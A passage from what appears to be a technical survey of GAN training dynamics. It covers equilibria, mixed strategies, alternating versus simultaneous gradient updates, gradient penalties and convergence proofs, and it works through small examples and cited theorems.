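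If the discriminator instead measures features that do not change when the signal is shifted, the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, all with V = 0. The generators at these equilibria approach the true generator as n grows.

Zhang's result for a third discriminator, which measures a signal's power along d directions with complex coordinates, bears more directly on why training settles. Zhang found points where both gradients vanish, V is zero and the generator is close to the true one, but the discriminator could still raise V by changing its parameters. Zhang then ran simultaneous gradient steps from close to such a point, using signals of four values. With 100 samples, the generator moved away in most runs. With 10,000 samples, it stayed close for 10,000 steps, although V rose slowly in most runs when Zhang continued to a million. In simulations that approximated infinitely small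 steps, the generator's error stayed constant in most runs, and the instability came mainly from the discriminator. Zhang calls it an open problem why real GANs might converge to good solutions that are not Nash equilibria.

*Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) presents a linear GAN and a theorem that it always has a Nash equilibrium. The theorem may be true, but the proof does not establish it. The proof requires V to be concave in the discriminator's matrix T, and justifies this by saying that a convex function is applied to a quantity linear in T. That combination is convex, not concave. The proof also treats the set of allowed matrices as "effectively convex" because of a penalty term, without showing that it is convex.

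### Mixed equilibria

Many games that have no equilibrium in fixed strategies have one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random. In a GAN, a generator with a mixed strategy draws one network from a distribution before producing each sample. Glicksberg's theorem, which extends von Neumann's result for finite games to continuous ones, guarantees a mixed equilibrium if both players choose from closed, bounded sets and the payoff is continuous. *DUEL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models through self-play, uses the theorem for networks with bounded weights, and the same argument applies to a GAN with bounded weights and a continuous payoff V.

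The parameters in the Gaussian example are not bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the game still has a mixed equilibrium. The generator keeps w = 1 and draws u from N(0, 3), while the discriminator is constant, with a = b = 0. Each generator in the mixture produces samples with variance 1, and their means vary with variance 3, so the mixture as a whole is N(0, 4), which is the data distribution. Neither player can improve, and the value is 0. The discriminator a = ½, which scored ½ against the minimax generator, would score −1 against the mixture.

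Two generators are enough here. If u is √3 half the time and −√3 the other half, the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 4. A quadratic discriminator can detect only differences in mean and variance, so it cannot detect that the samples now form two separate humps.

Randomising lowers the value the generator can guarantee from ½ to 0. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) illustrates the same advantage with rock-paper-scissors. A player who must commit to one move loses 1 every time, while a player who picks each move a third of the time loses nothing on average.

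Arora and colleagues proved that a finite mixture of generators can also give an approximate equilibrium when the players are neural networks. They call a pair an ε-approximate equilibrium if, for some number v, the generator keeps V below v + ε against every discriminator, and the discriminator keeps V above v − ε against every generator. Suppose the discriminator has p parameters and, for any point, some generator puts nearly all its samples there. An unlimited mixture can then copy the data by drawing a data point and using the generator that outputs it. Arora and colleagues show that a random selection of roughly p log(p)/ε² of these generators does almost as well against every discriminator at once. This selection and a discriminator that always outputs one half form an ε-approximate equilibrium.

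By the same definition, no single generator-discriminator pair in the Gaussian example is an approximate equilibrium with ε below ¼. The discriminator can reach at least ½ against any single generator, and the generator can bring the value to 0 or less against any single discriminator. So v + ε must be at least ½ and v − ε at most 0, which together require ε ≥ ¼.

### Why mixtures do not explain a single pair

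It is hard to see how a mixed equilibrium could describe where a single generator and discriminator settle. In the Gaussian example, a pair that settles at the minimax solution has V = ½, while every mixed equilibrium has value 0. The mixture matches the data only as a whole, and a generator drawn from it doesn't look like the one in a settled pair. For example, a generator from the mixture with w = 1 and u = √3 has V = 2 against its best discriminator, four times the value for the minimax generator.

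A run that cycles passes through many generators, which together could in principle resemble a mixture. Sampling from that mixture would require choosing a random checkpoint for each sample. In practice, people use a single checkpoint or average the weights instead. Averaging the weights of the generators with u = √3 and u = −√3 gives u = 0, which is the minimax generator rather than a mixture of the two.

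*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) presents an algorithm that aims for a mixed equilibrium. The algorithm keeps a distribution over weights for each player, and in every round it increases the probability of networks that did well against the opponent's distribution. The paper proves that the average over T rounds approaches the equilibrium value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. A variant that looks one step ahead improves this to 1/T if the gradients are exact.

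A computer cannot store a full distribution over weights, so Hsieh and colleagues drew samples from it using gradient steps with added noise. The computation grows with the square of the number of rounds, because each round uses all the earlier samples. Their practical method, Mirror-GAN, therefore replaces each distribution with its mean, which leaves a single generator and a single discriminator. In the Gaussian example, the mean of the equilibrium mixture is w = 1 and u = 0, with a constant discriminator. That pair is not an equilibrium, because the discriminator can raise V from 0 to ½.

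After 100,000 steps on photographs of bedrooms, Mirror-GAN produced reasonable images, while training with Adam had produced good images earlier but ended in noise. The comparison was by eye, without scores. The result supports adding noise and averaging as a training method, but Mirror-GAN returns only one pair of networks, so it cannot show that mixed equilibria explain why single pairs settle.

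Arora and colleagues also trained small mixtures of five generators and five discriminators, each with its own learned probability. On CIFAR-10, the mixture achieved an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for one pair and 7.34 for a single pair with five times as many parameters. However, gradient training tended to shrink the probabilities of some networks, so they added a penalty to keep the probabilities even.

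*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves a convergence result for noisy gradient training of a whole population of networks. If the population's distribution over parameters starts close enough to the unique mixed equilibrium of a game with an added randomness term, it converges to that equilibrium exponentially fast.

Arora and colleagues applied mixtures to a single generator and discriminator by building the mixture into one larger network. This network runs the noise through all the generators, and a small switching network picks one output at random. The result is an approximate equilibrium between two single networks, in which the discriminator always outputs one half. However, the generator's size grows like p², where p is the number of discriminator parameters. For a discriminator with a million parameters, p²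 is a trillion, before the other factors in the bound.

In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) examined why a single pair of networks is enough, which they say earlier work on mixtures had failed to explain. Their argument is that V is badly behaved as a function of the weights but well behaved as a function of what the networks represent. In a Wasserstein GAN, V is linear in both the discriminator function and the distribution of the generator's samples. Mixtures of networks therefore have an equilibrium, a small mixture comes close to it, and one larger network per player can imitate the small mixture. Gidel and colleagues interpret the result as the solution of a game between players of limited capacity.

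Both theorems are about whether an equilibrium exists, and Arora and colleagues call convergence "widely open". The equilibrium they construct also looks unlike the long training runs on record. BigGAN's discriminator classified more than 98% of its training images correctly, whereas at that equilibrium it would have been guessing.

In the Gaussian example, a single network could imitate the mixture only by violating the game's bound of 1 on the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The generator z₁ + √3·z₂, with two independent noise inputs, reproduces the data exactly, but its largest singular value is 2. Allowing it would make the game realizable. Under the bound, the best single generator still leaves V at ½, and neither Nash nor mixed equilibrium can account for training that settles there.

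## How taking turns changes the dynamics in small games

The minimax solution of the Gaussian example is a fixed point of training but not a Nash equilibrium, and whether training settles there depends on the update rule. In games with one or two parameters per player, the updates are simple enough to follow by hand, and the order of the steps can determine whether training settles, cycles or spirals outwards.

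### Circles and spirals in V = xy

Let x minimise V = xy and let y maximise it, with equal learning rates. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). One round of simultaneous steps is

x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) every round. At η = 0.1 the distance grows by only half a percent per round, but after 1,000 rounds it has grown about 145-fold. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it. Giving the two players different learning rates does not stop it either, since *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) notes that the point is unstable under simultaneous steps for every pair of positive constant rates.

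The combined step is always at right angles to the line from (0, 0) to the current point. Infinitely small steps of this kind would trace a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

In an alternating round, y moves first and x responds to its new value:

y′ = y + ηx

x′ = x − ηy′

These steps leave the quantity x² + y² + ηxy unchanged. The second line gives x′ + ηy′ = x, so x′² + ηx′y′ = x′x = x² − ηxy′. Adding y′² gives x² + y′(y′ − ηx), and y′ − ηx = y by the first line. The total is therefore x² + y′y = x² + y² + ηxy. If x moves first instead, the conserved quantity is x² + y² − ηxy.

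For η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium (0, 0), and the parameters stay on it during training. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026, and one full loop takes about 63 rounds. Taking turns replaces an outward spiral with a cycle, but the parameters do not converge to the equilibrium.

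Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the same for bilinear games with any number of parameters, where V = xᵀAy for some matrix A. If the geometric mean of the two learning rates is less than 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, the parameters stay bounded and also stay away from the equilibrium. From almost every starting point, they come back arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The theorem also allows the geometric mean to equal 2/‖A‖, but this seems to be a mistake, because in V = xy with η = 2, training goes from (1, 0) to (−3, 2) and then to (5, −4), and the parameters keep growing.

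Bailey and colleagues explain the difference by treating both update rules as numerical approximations of the same smooth motion, which conserves a form of energy, as a planet in orbit does. Simultaneous steps correspond to Euler's method, which steadily adds energy. Alternating steps correspond to the leapfrog method, which physicists use for planetary orbits because its energy error stays bounded.

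The matrix J for one round gives a quick test that also works for the games below. Its determinant is the factor by which a round changes the area of a small patch of starting points. When the eigenvalues are a complex pair, which means that training circles the fixed point, each has an absolute value equal to the square root of the determinant. Suppose that each player has one parameter, and write p and r for the second derivatives of V in x and in y, and c for the mixed derivative. The determinants are

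alternating: (1 − ηp)(1 + τηr)

simultaneous: (1 − ηp)(1 + τηr) + τη²c²

The coupling c does not appear in the alternating formula because each half of an alternating round changes only one player's parameter. In each half, the coupling slides the patch sideways, like pushing the top of a deck of cards, without changing its area. In V = xy, p and r are zero and c is 1, so the determinant is 1 for alternating steps and 1 + τη² for simultaneous steps.

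### The Dirac-GAN and the gradient penalty

Mescheder and colleagues showed that the same cycling occurs in what may be the smallest possible GAN, the Dirac-GAN. All the data sit at the point 0. The generator puts every sample at a single point θ, and the discriminator's score is D(x) = φx, a straight line with slope φ. The objective is

V = f(φθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The game is realizable, because θ = 0 reproduces the data exactly, and its only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. Near it, V is a constant plus ½φθ, which gives the same dynamics as V = xy with half the coupling. Simultaneous training moves away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. With alternating training, both eigenvalues have absolute value exactly 1 for η up to 4, and in simulations the parameters cycled stably.

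While the generated point is to the right of the data, the discriminator's slope rises, which pushes the point to the left. The slope is therefore greatest when the point reaches 0, so the point overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side. Even a generator that starts at 0 moves away if the discriminator has a slope, because D(0) = 0 whatever the slope, so training the discriminator there does not flatten it.

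Taking extra discriminator steps does not make the parameters converge. With k discriminator steps per generator step, the eigenvalues behave as if the learning rate were √k times larger, and they still have absolute value 1 as long as the step size is not too large. Mescheder and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator a different learning rate, but the parameters still did not converge.

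They argue that image GANs have a similar problem. Real images probably lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and the discriminator's slope perpendicular to that surface doesn't affect its scores for real images. Earlier work had proved local convergence when the data are spread over the whole space and certain other conditions hold. The Dirac-GAN shows that the assumption about the data matters.

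The remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope. In the Dirac-GAN, the R1 penalty subtracts (γ/2)φ² from the discriminator's objective, where φ is the slope and γ is the penalty's strength. This zero-centred penalty pulls the slope towards zero. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is then attracting for any positive γ, under both simultaneous and alternating updates, if the learning rates are small enough.

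When the penalty is applied to V = xy, what counts as "small enough" depends on the update rule. The discriminator maximises xy − (γ/2)y², so r = −γ. The determinant for alternating updates is 1 − τηγ, which is below 1 for any positive γ, while the determinant for simultaneous updates is 1 − τηγ + τη², which is below 1 only if γ is greater than η. With η = γ = 0.1 and τ = 1, alternating training shrinks the distance by a factor of about 0.995 per round, while simultaneous training cycles for ever.

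A stronger penalty also slows the circling. Mescheder and colleagues found that, for the Dirac-GAN with equal and very small learning rates, the rotation near the equilibrium disappears when the penalty strength γ exceeds 1.

Some other popular remedies fail on this example. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when the generated point crosses 0, and a discriminator trained for a fixed number of steps per round cannot follow the jump. WGAN-GP, a variant whose penalty pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, also fails to converge. Adding random noise to the real and generated samples does make training converge, because the discriminator is then trained on data on both sides of 0, where a nonzero slope increases its loss.

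The algorithm in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* uses a related form of damping, which pulls the maximising player towards a slowly moving copy of its past position. The copy eventually catches up with the player, so the damping doesn't change the game's fixed points.

Mescheder and colleagues extended their result on gradient penalties to general GANs. With either the R1 or the R2 penalty, both update rules converge if the learning rates are small and training starts close enough to a solution. The proof assumes that the generator matches the data at the solution (the realizable case), that the discriminator outputs zero on and around the data, and that the discriminator is rich enough to detect any departure from the solution. Because many settings of a neural network's weights give the same function, the theorem guarantees convergence to a set of equivalent solutions rather than a particular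 point. Mescheder and colleagues left the non-realizable case for future work.

### Settling at a point that is not an equilibrium

In the non-realizable Gaussian example, the generator's shift u and the discriminator's linear coefficient b are both 0 at the minimax solution. With w and a held at their solution values of 1 and ½, the objective is

V = ½ + ½u² − (u + b)²

The generator gains by moving u if the discriminator stays at b = 0, but loses if the discriminator responds with b = −u, so the training dynamics depend on how quickly the discriminator responds.

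The slope of V is −(u + 2b) in u and −2(u + b) in b. With very small steps, the generator moves u at rate u + 2b, and the discriminator moves b at rate −2τ(u + b). On its own, the generator pushes u away from zero at rate 1, and the discriminator pulls b towards zero at rate 2τ. The coupling between them makes the motion spiral, or go straight inwards if τ is large. Training settles if the pull is stronger than the push, which requires τ > ½.

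With steps of finite size, a simultaneous round is

u′ = (1 + η)u + 2ηb

b′ = −2τηu + (1 − 2τη)b

An alternating round has the same line for b′, but the generator uses the new b:

u′ = (1 + η − 4τη²)u + 2η(1 − 2τη)b

The determinant is (1 + η)(1 − 2τη) for alternating steps, and simultaneous steps add 4τη² to it. Setting each determinant equal to 1 gives the smallest ratio at which training settles:

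alternating: τ > 1/(2(1 + η))

simultaneous: τ > 1/(2(1 − η))

At η = 0.1 the thresholds are 0.455 and 0.556, so the two rules behave differently at τ = ½. The simultaneous matrix has rows (1.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.9), with determinant 1.01. Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by about 1.005. The alternating matrix has rows (1.08, 0.18) and (−0.1, 0.9), with determinant 0.99, and each round multiplies the distance by about 0.995. After 1,000 rounds, a disturbance has grown about 145-fold under simultaneous training and shrunk to 0.7% of its original size under alternating training. The growth is the same as in V = xy because both games' simultaneous matrices have eigenvalues 1 ± 0.1i.

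The full game also includes w and a. Clipping holds w at 1. A small error in a does not affect u or b to first order, and each round multiplies that error by 1 − 8τη. The ratio τ must be below 1/(4η), because above that limit the discriminator overshoots the best value of a by more each round. The table gives the factor by which each round multiplies a disturbance at η = 0.1. Where u and b have two different real eigenvalues, the table gives the larger.

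| τ | u and b, alternating | u and b, simultaneous | a, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.006 | 1.014 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.959 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.860 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 1.40 |

Alternating training therefore settles when the learning-rate ratio is between 0.455 and 2.5, and simultaneous training when it is between 0.556 and 2.5. The range where only alternating training settles is about η wide, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it would run from roughly 0.4995 to 0.5005. The order of the steps has a minor effect in this game compared with the learning-rate ratio, but it is decisive in V = xy, where neither player has any damping of its own.

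Here, training converges to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The generator gains no lasting advantage by changing u, because the discriminator changes b within the next few rounds and removes it. The calculation assumes exact gradients and a start close to the solution.

A gradient penalty helps here too, although the convergence theorem does not cover this case. The R1 penalty on N(0, 4) data subtracts (γ/2)(4a² + b²) from the discriminator's objective. At γ = 1, the fixed value of a moves from 0.5 to about 0.27, which makes the discriminator flatter. With very small steps, the generator's outward push falls from 1 to 0.36 and the discriminator's braking rises from 2τ to 2.36τ, so training settles more easily, for any τ above about 0.15. The generator still ends at w = 1 and u = 0, which is still not a Nash equilibrium because the generator could do better against a fixed discriminator.

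### The extra term in the generator's loss

The effect of taking turns can be written as a change to the generator's loss, for any zero-sum game. In alternating training, the generator uses the gradient of V at the discriminator's new parameters, φ′ = φ + τη∇φV. For small learning rates, this gradient is approximately

∇θ [V + (τη/2)P], where P = ‖∇φV‖²

P is the squared length of the discriminator's gradient, which measures how fast the discriminator could improve. A generator that moves second therefore in effect minimises V plus a penalty on P, which steers it away from places where the discriminator is about to gain a lot. In the Gaussian example, P = 4(u + b)², and the approximation is exact because V is quadratic in u and b. At η = 0.1 and τ = ½, the extra term reduces the generator's outward push from 1 to 0.8, so the first entry of the alternating matrix is 1.08 rather than 1.1.

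Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, analysed both update rules more fully with a technique called backward error analysis. It looks for a smooth motion that passes almost exactly through the points that the discrete steps visit, with an error per round of order η³. In a zero-sum game, each network's part of that motion follows the gradient of a slightly modified loss. Writing Q = ‖∇θV‖² for the squared length of the generator's gradient, and taking one step per network in each round, the modified losses are:

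| | Discriminator minimises | Generator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | −V + (τη/4)P − (τη/4)Q | V − (η/4)P + (η/4)Q |
| Alternating | −V + (τη/4)P − (τη/4)Q | V − (η/4)(1 − 2τ)P + (η/4)Q |

Each network's loss has a term that penalises its own gradient when large, which stabilises training. In simultaneous training, each loss also has a term with a minus sign that rewards a large gradient for the opponent, which can make training unstable. Taking turns adds (τη/2)P to the generator's loss, as calculated above. The table shows that the generator's coefficient on P is then negative for τ below ½, zero at ½ and positive above it. Above ½, both losses therefore penalise a large discriminator gradient. Rosca and colleagues also found that ratios above ½ worked best when they trained image GANs with alternating updates.

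With equal learning rates, the extra terms in the table explain the behaviour of V = xy, where P = x² and Q = y². In simultaneous training, they push both x and y away from zero, so the parameters spiral outwards. In alternating training, they push y away from zero and x towards zero with equal strength, so the parameters cycle.

The formulas are less reliable when the learning rates differ. For V = xy with τ = ¼, the alternating losses in the table predict an outward spiral, but the true updates conserve x² + y²/τ + ηxy. The updates therefore cycle at any ratio of learning rates, provided the rates are small enough.

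The discrepancy comes from how the theorem measures time. Each network follows the smooth motion for a time equal to its own learning rate, so unequal rates put the two networks on different time scales. If both use the same time scale and the discriminator moves τ times as fast, the generator's coefficient on P is −τη/4 in simultaneous training and +τη/4 in alternating training. The discriminator's coefficient on Q becomes −η/4 in both. For V = xy with alternating training, these corrected terms cancel at every ratio, as they should. Taking turns then reverses the sign of the generator's P term at every ratio, and ½ is not a special case.

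The ½ in the table is unrelated to the threshold of ½ in the Gaussian example. That threshold is the generator's outward push (1) divided by the discriminator's braking per unit of τ (2), and a game with different curvatures would have a different threshold.

Rosca and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis holds only when the learning rates are small enough for errors of order η³ to be negligible, and that it describes plain gradient steps rather than Adam. With the non-saturating loss, the game is not zero-sum, and the effect of the modified terms has to be worked out separately.

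### How fast alternating training converges

Theorems on the speed of alternating training apply either to the last iterate, meaning the parameters at the end of training, or to the average of the parameters over all rounds. In V = xy, only the average approaches zero. Each round adds ηx to y, so after T rounds the average of x is (y_T − y_0)/(ηT), where y_0 and y_T are the first and last values of y. Alternating training keeps y bounded, so the average of x shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the same argument works for y. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, both averages are within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 rounds, while the parameters are still about 1 away from it. In simultaneous training, y grows exponentially, and the average eventually grows with it.

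*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the players' average strategies converge at a 1/T rate in games where each player chooses a probability distribution over a finite list of moves. After each gradient step, the update moves the player to the nearest valid distribution. The theorem requires an equilibrium in which both players use every move, and a learning rate η that is small compared with the smallest equilibrium probability. After T steps, the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, is at most (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT), where A is the payoff matrix.

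In rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the largest learning rate that the theorem allows is about 0.19. At that rate, the bound is about 54/T after T rounds, or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds. In simulations of this game by Nan and colleagues, the strategies first hit the boundary of the valid distributions, losing energy each time, and then settled into a cycle inside it. The average of the strategies therefore converges, although the strategies themselves keep cycling.

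Without such an equilibrium, they proved the 1/T rate only for training that starts close to an equilibrium. A separate computer search for worst cases, over runs of up to 50 rounds, suggested that alternating steps reach a 1/T rate more generally, while simultaneous steps are limited to 1/√T.

Work on regret describes the same advantage from one player's point of view. Regret is how much more a player would have gained by using the best fixed strategy throughout. When players take turns, each strategy faces the opponent's strategies from both before and after the opponent's next move, and alternating regret counts both. Bailey and colleagues showed that a player who takes gradient steps in an unconstrained bilinear game has bounded alternating regret, however the opponent plays.

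*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) proves that a player with d possible moves can keep alternating regret below 8 log d however many rounds are played, even against an adversary. If both players do this in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of (log d)/T, where T is the number of rounds. The method modifies Hedge, an algorithm that gives more probability to moves with lower past losses. It cannot be applied directly to a GAN, whose players use gradient descent to adjust weights rather than probabilities over a list of moves.

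Results about the last iterate are closer to GAN training in which the final networks are kept. Most of them assume that V curves upwards in the generator's parameters and downwards in the discriminator's by at least some minimum amount, which guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium. The condition number κ is the largest curvature or coupling divided by the smallest curvature. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, near the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed is proportional to κ for alternating training and to κ² for simultaneous training.

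For κ = 100, the guaranteed rates imply that alternating training needs about 920 rounds to reduce the distance to equilibrium 100-fold, while simultaneous training needs about 184,000. Simultaneous training takes longer because it needs a very small learning rate when the coupling is strong. For example, consider V = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 with τ = 1 and η = 0.1. The alternating determinant is 0.9², so the distance shrinks by 10% per round, the same as when the coupling is 1 instead of 10. The simultaneous determinant is 1.81, so training diverges. Simultaneous training converges only for η below about 0.02, and even at its best learning rate it shrinks the distance by about half a percent per round.

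Zhang and colleagues also studied games in which only the discriminator has curvature and the coupling acts on every generator parameter, such as the penalised game V = xy − (γ/2)y². At γ = 0.1, their theorems give learning rates of 0.5 for alternating training and 0.025 for simultaneous training. At these rates, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.975 with alternating steps and by 0.999 with simultaneous steps.

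These are local results, valid only near the equilibrium. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved that the advantage holds from any starting point. They used separate condition numbers κx and κy for the two players and κxy for the coupling. Up to constant factors and a term that depends on the desired accuracy, the number of rounds is

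simultaneous: κx + κy + κxy²

alternating: at most κx + κy + κxy(√κx + √κy)

If all three condition numbers are 100, these come to 10,200 for simultaneous training and 2,200 for alternating training. The simultaneous figure is also a lower bound for any constant learning rates, so the gap does not come from a loose analysis of simultaneous training.

Lee and colleagues also designed Alex-GDA, which alternates updates but computes each gradient at a point slightly beyond the current parameters. It needs only about κx + κy + κxy rounds, or 300 in the same example, and its last iterate converges even when V = xy.

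*Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) gives a more general reason to update the players differently. It studies quadratic games in which V is convex for one player and concave for the other, and compares the best possible methods that use past gradients. The best method that may update the two players differently converges about 2.6 times as fast as any method that updates them identically, or about 1.3 times as fast if V has a minimum curvature for both players. Alternation is one way to update the players differently, but the result concerns the best method of each type, so it does not show how well plain alternating steps perform.

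These last-iterate theorems all assume that the game has a Nash equilibrium, so they cannot explain why training settles in a game without one. In the Gaussian example, V curves downwards in u, the opposite of what the theorems require. The only evidence that training settles in this example is the eigenvalues at the minimax solution.

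## Simple GANs in which settling can be proved or ruled out

Two-parameter games don't show whether training still settles when the generator has a matrix of weights or the discriminator can be any smooth function. A few GANs of this kind are simple enough to analyze, and training provably converges in some of them and cannot converge in others. Whether the generator can match the data does not by itself determine which happens.

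### Convergence when the generator can match the data

Nagarajan and Kolter proved, in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, that simultaneous training converges if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. Their objective is

V = E[f(D(x))] + E[f(−D(G(z)))]

where f is concave. Choosing f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original GAN, and f(t) = t gives the Wasserstein GAN.

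The theorem needs four conditions. The strongest is realizability, which requires that at the equilibrium the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator's score is zero everywhere on the data. Second, the function f must curve downwards at 0. Third, any small change to either network's weights must either have a measurable effect or leave an equally good solution. Fourth, generators close to the equilibrium must cover the same region as the data, a condition that the Dirac-GAN violates.

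When the discriminator outputs zero, it does not push the generator away from the solution. The downward curve of f pulls the discriminator back towards zero. The generator has no such pull of its own, but its errors change the discriminator's gradient, and the discriminator's response corrects the generator.

One of their examples has data uniform on [−1, 1], a generator az with z also uniform on [−1, 1], and a discriminator with score φx². The equilibrium is a = 1 and φ = 0. With the original objective, the second derivative of V in φ is −0.1 there, so the determinant for an alternating round is 1 − 0.1τη and training spirals inwards. With the Wasserstein objective, that derivative is 0 and the determinant is exactly 1, so the parameters circle the equilibrium, although the generator can match the data under both objectives. Nagarajan and Kolter's plots of the paths for very small steps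 show the same contrast.

To fix this, they add P, the squared length of the discriminator's gradient, to the generator's loss. Alternating training adds a small amount of the same term automatically, but here its strength can be chosen freely. They proved that training with this penalty converges locally for every concave f, including the Wasserstein case.

The proofs treat each step as infinitely small. Simultaneous and alternating training then follow the same path, so the theorem also covers alternating training at small enough learning rates. It holds with the non-saturating loss too, because the two generator losses behave the same way near a discriminator that outputs zero.

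Feizi, Farnia and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding GANs*, obtained a global result, not just a local one, for a GAN they call the quadratic GAN. The data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix K in d dimensions. The generator multiplies r standard normal numbers by a d × r matrix G, so its samples have covariance GGᵀ. The discriminator is D(x) = ½xᵀ(I − A)x, where I is the identity matrix and A has no negative eigenvalues. Scaled to match the Gaussian example, the objective is

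V = ½Tr[(I − A)K] − ½Tr[(A⁻¹ − I)GGᵀ]

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, A is 1 − a in the notation of the Gaussian example.

When r = d, the generator can match any covariance. Feizi and colleagues proved that alternating training is then globally stable if it updates the covariance GGᵀ and A directly, because V is linear in GGᵀ and concave in A. Real training updates G and a matrix H with A = HHᵀ, and V is not convex-concave in G and H. For this case they proved global stability only when K is the identity.

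That proof uses a quantity that is zero at the solution and positive elsewhere. In one dimension it is

(G² − 1 − log G²) + (A − 1 − log A)

With infinitely small training steps, it falls at a rate proportional to (1 − 1/A)²(G² + A), which is never negative. The plain distance between the two covariances would not work, because it sometimes rises before training reaches the solution.

Convergence is harder to prove for neural networks. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved that alternating training of two networks with one hidden layer each, starting from random weights, converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium with high probability. The result requires the objective to be strongly convex in the minimising network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, with the two sets of outputs interacting only through a bilinear term.

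They argue that, around random starting weights, small weight changes can move a wide network's outputs in every direction. V's good behaviour as a function of the outputs then carries over to the weights. They also bound the total distance the weights travel, so the weights never leave the region where this holds.

These conditions are far from ordinary GAN training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the hidden layers need about n³/d neurons for n training examples of dimension d. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that would be about 40 billion neurons. The learning rates in the proof make the maximising network at least 18 times faster than the minimising one. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists, an assumption Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis link to the realizable case for GANs. A GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, so the objective does not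 combine the two networks' outputs in a bilinear term.

### Generators with too few noise inputs

When r is smaller than d and the data vary in every direction, the quadratic GAN is non-realizable. With r = 1 in two dimensions, for example, all the generator's samples lie on a line. The generator does best by choosing the line along which the data vary most and matching their spread along it, which is the solution principal component analysis would find.

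Feizi and colleagues proved that alternating training is not globally stable in this case, no matter how many steps each network takes per round. In their version, the discriminator's matrix A must cover exactly the same directions as the generator's samples. Gradient steps don't change those directions, so a generator that starts on the wrong line stays there.

Suppose the data have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The minimax generator lies on the first axis and leaves V = ½. A generator that starts on the second axis can only match the variance along that axis, which leaves V = 2, and one that starts on the diagonal between the axes leaves V = 1.25. Along any fixed line the problem is one-dimensional and realizable, so training can settle, but the solution it reaches depends on where it started. Extra discriminator steps cannot help because they never change the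 line either.

Their experiments with ordinary networks had a similar outcome. They trained Wasserstein GANs on 32-dimensional normal data, with five discriminator steps per generator step. When the generator and discriminator were both neural networks, some runs oscillated and others settled at different poor solutions. With linear generators, the runs that used a gradient penalty did not oscillate, but they still ended at poor solutions that varied with the starting weights.

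Zhu, Jiao and Tse (2019) removed the restriction in *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* by letting A cover every direction. They concluded that with r = 1, alternating training is generally not even locally asymptotically stable, so parameters that start close to the solution need not converge to it.

Their proof, however, uses data with variance 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second. The example is realizable, because a generator with a single noise input can match these data exactly. The failure is also mild. When the generator is at its solution, the discriminator's coefficient on the second axis can take any small positive value without creating a gradient, so a disturbance to that coefficient persists but the samples remain perfect.

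Zhu and colleagues also simulated the case where every parameter starts slightly off its solution value. The coefficient rose steadily while the other parameters fluctuated around their solution values. They attribute the general problem to the gap between the minimax value and the value when the discriminator commits first, but acknowledge that this gap is zero in their example.

For data that spread in every direction, a simpler argument gives a stronger conclusion. The discriminator's gradient vanishes only if

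K = A⁻¹GGᵀA⁻¹

With r = 1 the right-hand side has rank 1, while K has rank 2 or more, so no choice of networks satisfies the equation. The game therefore has no fixed point at which A is invertible, and no learning-rate ratio can make training converge to one. If A stays bounded and invertible, its average change per round must tend to zero, so the average of A⁻¹GGᵀA⁻¹ over many rounds must equal K. The generator then has to keep changing direction.

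The discriminator makes the generator turn. Suppose the generator is on the first axis. The discriminator gains by shrinking its coefficient on the second axis, A₂₂, towards zero, because there are real samples in that direction and no generated ones. With very small steps, any small component of the generator along the second axis grows at rate 1/A₂₂ − 1. This rate is 1 when A₂₂ is ½, 9 when it is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01.

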